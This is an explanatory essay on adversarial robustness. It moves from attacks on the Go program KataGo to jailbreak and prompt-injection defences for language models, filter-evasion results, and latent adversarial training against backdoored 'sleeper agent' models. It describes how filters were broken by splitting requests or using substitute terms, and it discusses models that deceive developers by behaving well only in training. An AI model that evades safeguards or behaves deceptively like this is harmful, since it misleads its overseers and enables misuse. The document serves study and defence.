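All three attacks used rings, which differed in their size, their position and the stones inside them. To a human player these differences are subtle and hardly change the defence, so someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the others. The victim program had been trained against nine versions and still lost to the next one.

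The defence also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the final victim lost 66% of its games against the undefended 2022 network it had started from. Go does not in principle require a trade-off between robustness and ordinary strength. The team had accepted some loss of strength when they chose the mixture of training games, so a better mixture might avoid it.

### Changing the network

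Wu had suggested that the type of network might cause the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network could learn to judge whether a group is alive by a local method that fails on large groups. Other programs with the same weakness, such as ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, also used convolutional networks.

To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, in which any two parts of the board can exchange information within one layer. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original cyclic attacker, which had never trained against it. After further training, an attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

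This program was much weaker than KataGo. Its training took 563 GPU-days, compared with over 41,000 for KataGo's May 2024 network, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. A larger transformer might do better, but the result shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks.

Tseng and colleagues thought self-play was a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. A 2025 experiment complicates this explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One was purely convolutional and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. The networks played 720 games against the original attacker,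 starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network 70.44% of the time and against the mixed network 23.91% of the time.

The convolutional network's losses suggest that the weakness doesn't require self-play. Large rings are also rare in human games, so both results fit Wu's explanation that the networks' training includes too few of them. But the networks were small and started from dangerous positions, so some of the losses may reflect weak play. The mixed network improved a lot, but nobody retrained the attacker against it. Training KataGo on hand-made positions had also stopped the original attacker, but new attackers still beat it.

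### Failed defences or costlier attacks

The main results of Tseng and colleagues support both a pessimistic and a more hopeful reading. The last column gives the attacker's total training computation, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the victim's.

| Victim | Attacker | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
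| 2022 network, undefended | Original cyclic | | 97% | | 10% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 91% | | | 6% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Cyclic | | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, more positions | Larger ring | | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last training partner | | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | First outsider | 81% | 4% | | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Second outsider | 91% | 5% | | 9% |
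| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | | | 78% | 467% |

On the pessimistic reading, the defences taught the programs particular attacks and not the idea behind them. Every defended program failed the test of human robustness, since an amateur could have avoided the losing mistakes virtually every time. Adaptive attackers beat every defence, mostly for a fraction of the victim's training cost. (The transformer is the exception only because its own training was so cheap. The extra training for its attacker took about 410 GPU-days, still less than the victim's 563.)

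On a hopeful reading, attacks became harder. No later attacker matched the original's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. The attackers that still won many games against defended versions of KataGo at 65,536 visits took between about 3,700 and 7,300 GPU-days in total, compared with 2,200 for the original. The gift attacker and the first outsider used less compute than the original, but deeper search largely defeated them. Tseng and colleagues therefore found fairly good inference-compute robustness against these two, though not against the strongest attackers.

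The protection this gives depends on what the attacker can reuse. The larger-ring attacker took 3,671 GPU-days to train in total, but only 293 of those came after the team took over an earlier attacker. Anyone who can download an existing attack needs only enough compute to update it. Most of the final victim's 28,296 GPU-days went on learning Go, while the defence itself, including the attackers trained for it, used about 6,600. The first outside attacker therefore needed about a fifth of the compute spent on the defence, although this was only about a twentieth of the victim's total.

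The failures at 4,096 visits are also weaker evidence of safety than they look. Both outsiders had stopped improving when the team ended their training, but longer training might still have produced a successful attack. The original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a method that worked against deep search. The last training partner's 42% shows that weaknesses remained at even greater depths. The nine rounds made them harder for an outsider to find, at least with the budgets the team tried.

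### Whether more attacks would be enough

Tseng and colleagues were encouraged that the victim could learn to resist a known attack with little compute, fewer than 40 GPU-days in most rounds. They suggested that a Go program might become fully robust by training against a large enough collection of attacks, if someone could find attacks using less compute. They also proposed training methods that keep a varied population of opponents, and defences that continue to learn while an attacker is probing them. Such defences would change the threat model, since all their attackers faced a fixed victim.

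Wu is more doubtful that examples alone can solve the problem. He told Go Magic in an interview that added examples had corrected the vast majority of the ring positions KataGo used to misjudge, but he called the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings vary in size, number of liberties, the kinds of eyes they contain and how they interact with neighbouring groups. These features can combine in an enormous number of ways, and Wu expects that the network will still misjudge some combinations however many examples it is trained on. If so, the collection Tseng and colleagues have in mind might have to be impossibly large unless the network learns to generalise better.

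According to KataGo's public training log, the project released its first official transformer networks in July 2026, described them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models, and began using them for self-play in late August. By mid-September, a transformer was its highest-rated network. Those ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, and the 2022 network also did well in such games while it was losing to the cyclic attacker. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against the new networks.

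## Training language models and their filters to resist hostile text

Defending a Go program is easier than defending a chatbot in two ways: the attacker has at most 362 moves to choose from at each turn, and the rules determine who has lost. A chatbot's attacker can send any text, and deciding whether the reply was harmful takes judgement.

### Why text is harder than images

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Because an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount, gradient attacks on text find a useful direction in the continuous space where the model represents tokens, then substitute a real token nearby. Nasr and colleagues consider these attacks still unreliable, because a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. The attacks are also slow. A well-known one makes 256,000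 queries to the model, in 500 steps of 512 queries each, to write a string of 20 tokens, whereas Mądry and colleagues needed only seven gradient steps for each training image.

Running a search like that at every training update would take a huge amount of compute for a large model. Defenders mostly collect attacks from people or other language models in batches instead, and train on the collection. As the model changes, the collection goes out of date, just as stored attacks on image classifiers do.

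Text also has no counterpart to the 8/255 limit, which usually kept a picture's right answer the same. Changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous, while a complete rewrite or a translation can leave the meaning intact. A cap on the number of changed words would therefore neither preserve the right answer nor cover the attacks that matter. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many attacks are possible. The team at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gathered 67 attack techniques, mostly from published research, public code and online forums. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, and the team says its list is not exhaustive.

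Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge of whether attacks succeeded with human labels on 600 responses. The judge missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. A defender who trains a model on such a judge's labels will teach the model some of the judge's mistakes.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried adversarial training on text with no limit on the attack. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues chose a deliberately simple task. Given three sentences of a story, a system had to write a fourth that didn't introduce an injury to any character. One language model proposed sentences. A second, much smaller model filtered them by estimating the probability that each contained an injury and rejecting any that scored above a threshold. The team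 treated every injury that got past the filter as a stand-in for a catastrophe, and wanted a system that, as far as anybody could tell, never let one through.

The team first trained the filter on about 166,000 labelled snippets, mostly from fan fiction, and then ran three rounds of attack. In the first, contractors wrote snippets describing an injury and could submit one only if the filter put the chance of injury below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that also fooled the filter. In the third, the contractors had an improved interface that highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower it. After each round, the team labelled the new snippets and trained a new filter on everything collected so far.

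The final filters rejected any sentence with an estimated chance of describing an injury above roughly 0.2%, which meant discarding 50 to 60% of the proposals. Quality barely fell, because the story writer could generate another sentence. Human raters preferred the filtered sentences in just over 49% of comparisons with unfiltered ones, where 50% would mean no loss.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure. With the tools, they took an average of 13 minutes to beat the original filter and 26 minutes to beat the final one. Without the tools, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). On ordinary snippets, each filter missed two or three of 2,447 injuries, so the team could not have used a conventional test set to tell which filter was harder to attack.

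The later filters caught most of the snippets that had beaten earlier ones. Snippets written against the final filter worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so most of its remaining weaknesses had been present in the earlier filters too. Similarly, the ring that beat the repaired KataGo network also beat the unrepaired one.

A few months later, Redwood Research admitted in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project "fell well short" of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. Random sampling still turned up failures. With the rewriting tools, a researcher took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character dies gruesomely, and the filter gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

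The team had several explanations. It had told contractors to push the filter's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a remark hinting at a killing the day before. As a result, the filter never trained on the worst failures and did not learn to stop them. The team had also updated the filter only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could reuse a trick that worked. Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning to recognise the style of its attackers' snippets. The filter, at 304 million parameters, was also probably too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Its apparent resistance depended on the very low threshold. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still passed more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted snippets, most of which contained injuries.

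Redwood did not take this as evidence that adversarial training fails in general, since better choices might have produced a better filter. That is fair, but the experiment also gives little support to the hope that training on a few thousand attacks will generalise to the rest. The time needed for an attack doubled from 13 minutes to 26, which is still short enough for anyone to attempt one.

### Training the model itself

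A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a language model to give help its developer has forbidden. The most direct defence is to train the model to refuse. Developers write or generate forbidden requests, wrap them in known attacks or in new ones produced by another model, and train the model to refuse the results. They add harmless requests with helpful replies, because otherwise the model could do well in training by refusing everything. A variant called deliberative alignment trains the model to reason explicitly about its rules before it answers.

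Refusal training alone has often been weak protection. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI tested the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every dangerous field tested, and a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked without changes.

Refusals can also disappear between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's flagship model that rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests when its separate filters were off. Earlier models had not behaved that way. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have made up for the model's missing refusals.

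A second approach changes the model's internal state instead of its reply. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's internal representation of a text $x$, a long list of numbers, and $h_\theta(x)$ the representation in the model under training. On harmful text, the training penalises

$$\max\left(0,\cos(h_\theta(x),h_0(x))\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering the penalty therefore moves the representation away from the one that used to produce harmful text, and the model's output then tends to break down. On harmless text, the training penalises the distance $\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\rVert$ to keep ordinary behaviour unchanged.

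This idea is attractive for resisting arbitrary inputs because dangerous answers to a request for a weapon may have much in common inside the model, however the request is phrased. A defence aimed at the answers therefore need not cover every phrasing. But training covers only the internal states its examples produce, so an attacker may find an input that leads to the same harmful answer through a different state.

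A third kind of training deals with prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that a model reads for its user. An assistant asked to summarise an email might find an order in it to forward the user's files. The model receives both the order and the user's request as tokens. StruQ, a defence from 2024, uses reserved markers to separate the user's instruction from the outside material, and software removes any such markers from the material itself. The model trains on examples in which the material contains a stray instruction and the right answer ignores it. Meta SecAlign, from 2025, trains the model on pairs of answers to the same input, one that follows the user and one that follows the planted instruction, to make the first more likely relative to the second. Developers use similar training to rank their own rules above a user's messages, so that a user can't switch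 the rules off by asking. Attackers may find ways around all these trained behaviours, and some designers prefer to limit what untrusted text can affect at all.

Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign were all among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in October 2025.

### Filters trained on synthetic examples

A developer who hosts a model can put separate filters around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters, which are the most thoroughly documented and were trained almost entirely on machine-written text. The training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The permitted content is as important as the forbidden content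 because it shows the filter what not to block.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers multiply these examples by translating, paraphrasing and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also prompt a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and add harmless conversations to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, they can revise the list and generate new training data, which is much faster than collecting real attacks.

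Sharma and colleagues used two filters. One reads the user's message before the model answers. The other reads the answer as the model produces it, and has to decide early enough to cut off a harmful one. It therefore learns to predict, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_t$ is the filter's estimate after $t$ tokens, training minimises

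$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}(y,p_t)$$

plus a term that keeps the filter good at predicting ordinary text. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a loss that grows as the estimate moves away from the truth.

To test an early version, the team offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all forbidden requests in a field. It invited 405 people, and those who took part spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. None got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter triggered.

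That version also refused far too many legitimate requests. Its successor increased refusals of Anthropic's ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95%. However, the strongest human testing was done on the earlier version, not the one with an acceptable refusal rate.

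A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had broken the two-filter design. Some attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces that the model put back together. Others got the model to answer in substitute terms that looked innocent to a filter that never saw the question. The attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This variation worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

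They replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to avoid running it on every conversation. A first stage that uses less compute can flag conversations on weaker evidence, because it only sends them on for closer inspection and refuses nothing itself.

The first stage that needs the least computation is a linear probe, which takes internal values the protected model already computes to answer, multiplies them by learned weights, and adds up the results. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the team estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter.

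Each of the probe's training labels covers a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may start exactly like a harmless one. If the loss counted every token equally, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of harm. The team instead weighted the loss at each token by $e^{z_t/\tau}$, where $z_t$ is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 1. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. As a result, the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless, but heavily penalized for a confident false alarm.

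In the final system, the probe scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger filter, whose score the system averages with the probe's. The table compares the versions. A high-risk attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Compute use is relative to the team's rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

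| System | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk attacks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter reading question and answer | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The savings are impressive and remove what had been the main practical objection to such filters. The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is weaker. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in their questions, their rewards and the model the filters protected. However, nobody got the final system to answer all eight questions in about 1,700 hours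 of attacks, whereas four attacks on the oldest system succeeded in doing so after an average of 27 hours' work each.

### What it means for a model to hold

Developers usually test their own safeguards by their own standards. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues published a comparison of four companies' leading models under the same attacks. They drew 1,000 random attack combinations from a pool of more than 100 million, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. They tried each combination that passed two small screening tests on 72 forbidden requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking, and counted it as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests.

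| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The last two costs come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They are estimates of the least an attacker would probably have to spend using FAR.AI's tools, assuming the pool contains a universal jailbreak. The announcement says they are "not a certificate of safety".

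The gap between the two pairs of models is so large that it almost certainly reflects a real difference in protection. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both described using filters of this kind. Greater general capability does not seem to explain the gap. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Within six months, the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. That is a far bigger gain than Redwood's doubling, although the institute still broke every model it tested.

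For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, "held" means that none of 1,500 fixed attacks met a stated bar. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws from a pool of 100 million combinations give 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the pool would succeed. The pool could still contain hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks, since 0.3% of it is 300,000. An attack that worked on 70% of requests would not have met the bar, though it might be enough for somebody who needs a few answers.

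The attacks also did not adapt to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive methods because running them against so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can work especially well on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The $14,000 is therefore the cost of one search method, and a better method could cost less. Expert guidance alone made universal jailbreaks 12 times as common for Grok 4.5 and 26 times as common for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

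Cunningham and colleagues' tests show that results can depend heavily on who is attacking. Testers in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts against the version with a small filter followed by a larger one, and found no universal jailbreaks. Experts outside the programme then found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Even if the price were reliable, $14,000 would hardly deter a government or a well-funded terrorist group, and whoever pays can share the result with others until the developer notices and blocks it. Testing with a fixed budget can usefully show that a defence has made attacks more expensive, but not that no failing inputs remain.

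All four models now have successors. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, publishes the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones with GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are consistent with FAR.AI's zeros, because one harmful answer is much easier to get than a method that works across a whole field. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance each time would have even odds of at least one success after about 50 attempts.

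Real attempts are far from independent. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. Only 1,179 participants had any success, but they produced more than 157,000 breaks, an average of about 133 each. A typical user is therefore less dangerous than the average rate suggests, and a skilled one is more so.

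Safeguards can also change after a test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to a fixed set of hazardous and benign biology questions. Between early October and early November 2026, most scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign questions to answering 57%.

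## Defences meant to remove weaknesses nobody has found

Adversarial training corrects only the failures that a search finds. In a 2018 survey of ways to improve a system's worst-case behaviour, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a hypothetical example in which finding a system's $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year of searching would then find about 24 failures, and a search a thousand times as long would find only ten more. Once in use, a system will encounter far more situations than its developers could test, so it will probably fail in ways they missed.

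Some inputs that would make a model fail can't be constructed in advance. A model might misbehave only when its input describes a future event nobody can predict in detail, or contains the prime factors of a number nobody can yet factor. Developers couldn't find such an input and add it to the training data, even if they suspected the weakness.

Christiano hoped to make the attacker's job easier, and to combine adversarial training with proofs and with tools for inspecting a network's internals. He was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something harmful rather than making a mistake. He argued that part of a network becomes capable only by being used in training, so any part that could do skilful harm must already be active on some training inputs, even if none of them triggers the harm. Somebody who understood what the network was computing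 might therefore notice the danger without seeing the trigger. Christiano warned that this argument is subtle and easy to get wrong. It also doesn't cover harm that takes no skill, such as repeating a memorised passage.

### Describing a failure instead of producing one

In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker describes a class of inputs instead of producing a specific input. Christiano calls the description a pseudo-input. One example is "an input that contains a news report from 2035". Descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" are not allowed, because every model fails on those by definition. Christiano wanted to permit only descriptions on which a good model could always behave acceptably, while still making it easy for an attacker to find one that exposes a bad model.

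Evan Hubinger developed the idea at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance and published it in 2019 as *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The aim is only to prevent unacceptable behaviour, such as deceiving the developers. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, as does failing to do anything useful.

Passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model has no undiscovered weaknesses. Hubinger calculated the chance of a later failure for a model that has behaved acceptably on $n$ training inputs and will receive $m$ more from the same source. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable response is $m/(m+n+1)$. After a million acceptable responses, the chance of a failure in the next million is about 50%. The assumption about failure rates is deliberately pessimistic, but the calculation also assumes that the new inputs resemble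 the old ones, which an attacker can prevent.

Relaxed adversarial training tries to estimate the chance of failure in another way. Let $C(M,x)$ mean that model $M$ behaves unacceptably on input $x$, and let $\alpha(x)$ mean that $x$ fits the description $\alpha$. For inputs that the model receives in use, Hubinger's approximation is

$$P(C(M,x))\approx\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha(x))\cdot P(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x))$$

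Suppose one input in 1,000 mentions that the model's developer has gone bankrupt, and the model would behave unacceptably on 20% of these. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.0002, or one failure per 5,000 inputs. The training program adds this number to the model's loss as a penalty. Far-fetched descriptions add little to the penalty because inputs that fit them are very unlikely.

The product counts only the failures that fit the description, so it can't exceed the true chance of failure. The two are equal if the description covers every failure. The description "any input at all" covers them all, but then the second factor is the unknown chance of failure that the developers wanted to know. The formula therefore helps only if the attacker can find descriptions specific enough for somebody to judge how the model would behave under them.

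This judgement has to be a prediction, because the model cannot be run on an input that nobody can write. Hubinger assigns this task to an "amplified" version of the model, such as a person who can consult the model while thinking. This judge proposes the descriptions and estimates both probabilities. It should have at least as much information as the model, including any condition the model checks before misbehaving.

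The judge relies on the model it is judging, so a bad model might corrupt the judge. Hubinger suggests using an earlier, trusted version of the model to check each new one, which works as long as no version becomes able to deceive the judge between checks.

A harder requirement is that the judge must be able to verify that a good model is good. The judge should start out uncertain and stay uncertain unless it can see how the model works, so that a bad model can't pass by being obscure. A capable model that is transparent enough to pass must therefore exist, and training must be able to find it. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition and sees little chance for the proposal if no transparency method can meet it.

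Training a model to satisfy a judge can also teach it to look acceptable when it isn't. Hubinger replied that the judge has to work only until the model becomes deceptive, so the developers face ordinary overfitting rather than a model trying to trick them. Christiano, who was more cautious about a similar risk, pointed out that repeatedly fixing the failures people can understand might leave exactly the ones they can't. He thought a project that was at all unsure of its methods should treat one potential catastrophe found this way as a near miss and seriously rework its approach.

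### Attacking the model's internal state

Researchers have tested a simpler form of the idea, in which the attacker changes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) was concerned about models that behave well only because they recognise that they are in training. Changing the activations might make such a model act as if it were in use, without anyone having to write an input that convinces it that it is.

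Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, treated a network as two functions. The early layers, $f$, turn an input into internal activations, and the remaining layers, $g$, turn those into an output. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),y_i)$$

This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues with the perturbation $\delta$ moved inside the network. It could remove a weakness that nobody has found. Suppose some unknown input $x'$ would make the model misbehave. If $f(x')$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the activations for an ordinary training input, the search covers $f(x')$ too. Activations are also continuous, so gradients can guide the search directly, as they do for images but not for text.

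No real input produces many of the states in the search, and training the system to resist these states may reduce its ordinary performance. It is also hard to know how large $\epsilon$ must be to include the states that real attacks cause. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose it, and their results depended heavily on which layer they attacked.

To test a defence against unknown weaknesses, the experimenters need to know of a weakness that the defence does not. Casper and colleagues therefore planted backdoors. A backdoor is a fault that somebody trains into a model so that a secret trigger makes it misbehave. They then trained the models further on clean data, with perturbations either inside the network or at the input, and checked how much of the backdoor was left. (For text, "at the input" meant the numbers that represent each token.)

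Training against internal attacks helped most with images. The team measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to 18 kinds of attack absent from training. Training against internal attacks improved this trade-off by 68% more than training against input attacks did. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature of the picture. Training against input attacks usually made the network less resistant to the new attacks.

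The gains on text were much smaller. For a classifier trained on Redwood Research's injury snippets, the advantage was about 1%, both against the contractors' attacks and against planted backdoors. In a chatbot with seven billion parameters, training against internal attacks removed backdoors better on one dataset, while training against input attacks did better on another. In some runs, both methods entrenched the backdoor further.

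### Aiming at a known kind of harm

Later in 2024, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific goal. Each training example has a request $x$, a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. The attacker looks for a change to the activations that makes the model give the harmful answer, and the trainer updates the model to give the harmless one anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses the method for comparison, writes the objective as

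$$\min_\theta\max_\delta\;L(g(f(x)+\delta),y)-L(g(f(x)+\delta),\tilde y)$$

In that version, the attacker takes 16 gradient steps, changing activations at four depths in the network, and the trainer then makes four updates to the model. This repeats at most 500 times, which is little training for a language model.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, and measured attack success rates with six existing methods.

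| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Request reworded by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Older token search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Newer token search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Long list of examples plus token search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

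The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The last column also includes attacks on the numbers that represent the input tokens, so its results can't be credited to the deeper perturbations alone. None of the six methods was an adaptive attack, and the team still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand.

The savings in computation are more convincing. An older defence, R2D2, searches for adversarial strings of real tokens during training. On Llama 2, it needed more than 700 times as many passes through the network as the new method and about 36 times as many GPU-hours, yet it did better on only one measure. Searching for attacks on the current model is therefore practical for language models too, provided the search takes place inside the network.

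The same team tested five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. They assumed that the defender knew roughly what the bad behaviour was but not what triggered it. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. One model scored −12.9 with the trigger present. Training it to prefer harmless answers raised this only to −8.7, while adding internal attacks raised it to 2.7, not far below its scores without the trigger. Another model improved less, from −4.6 to about zero. These are good results given that the defender did not know the triggers, and the team suggested that the method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until some signal appears.

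The evidence doesn't establish that this defence removes weaknesses nobody has found, because the defender had examples of harmful text to train against, and an unknown weakness may lead to harm nobody has thought of. Without such examples, the attacker used in training can only push the model away from good answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training without examples worked about as well as training with them against some jailbreaks, and much worse against others.

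They had also hoped that attacking activations would remove the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour instead of just suppressing it. To test this, they trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them up to 20 times on the same two examples. On average, this retraining restored 74.7% of the lost performance. When they also attacked activations during the forgetting stage, retraining still restored 59.9%. Most of the knowledge had apparently survived in an easily recovered form. The team said its results support the removal hypothesis but do not confirm it, and it tested no model with more than ten billion parameters.

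Later work has partly aimed to reduce the method's training requirements and side effects. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that the method needs more than 150,000 training examples and can severely damage a model's usefulness. Its own version trains on abstract traits instead of harmful requests and reports comparable resistance with a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) takes its statements from a set of personality questionnaires. The attacker pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and the trainer teaches it to keep disagreeing. If such a model also refuses to help with weapons, it has generalised from training that doesn't mention weapons, as a defence against unknown weaknesses needs to do. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026)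 reduces the training requirements in a different way, by not updating all of a model's parameters.

*Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal* reports that LAT appears to spread refusal more widely through a model's activations than ordinary safety training does. That would fit a deeper change than a simple block on certain requests, but it doesn't show how many inputs still make the model fail.

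### Voting among copies

Christiano's other proposal addresses weaknesses that a system inherits from the people who train it. Some inputs make people judge badly because they are deceptive, threatening or simply strange, and a system that learns to imitate people or win their approval will do the same. He proposed combining many copies of a flawed system into a group that is harder to attack than any one copy. Developers would train a new, faster system to imitate the group, build another group from copies of that system, and repeat the process.

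Combining copies works well against random errors. Suppose each of three copies fails 10% of the time, independently, and the group follows the majority. It fails if two or three copies fail, which has probability

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

The failure rate therefore falls from 10% to 2.8%. If three such groups then vote, it falls to about 0.23%. Christiano calls this reliability amplification.

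Most tasks don't have a single right answer for the copies to agree on. In Christiano's version, three copies discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals to approve. This requires good copies to recognise each other's good proposals. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random, copies that can't tell the good answers from the bad one will never get the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need similar abilities, because a much more capable malicious copy could mislead the others.

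*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk by Adam Kalai, describes a recent method related to this one that combines different models. The combination gives safety guarantees even if an adversary controls some of the models, as long as more than half are good. Kalai leaves open how to get good models.

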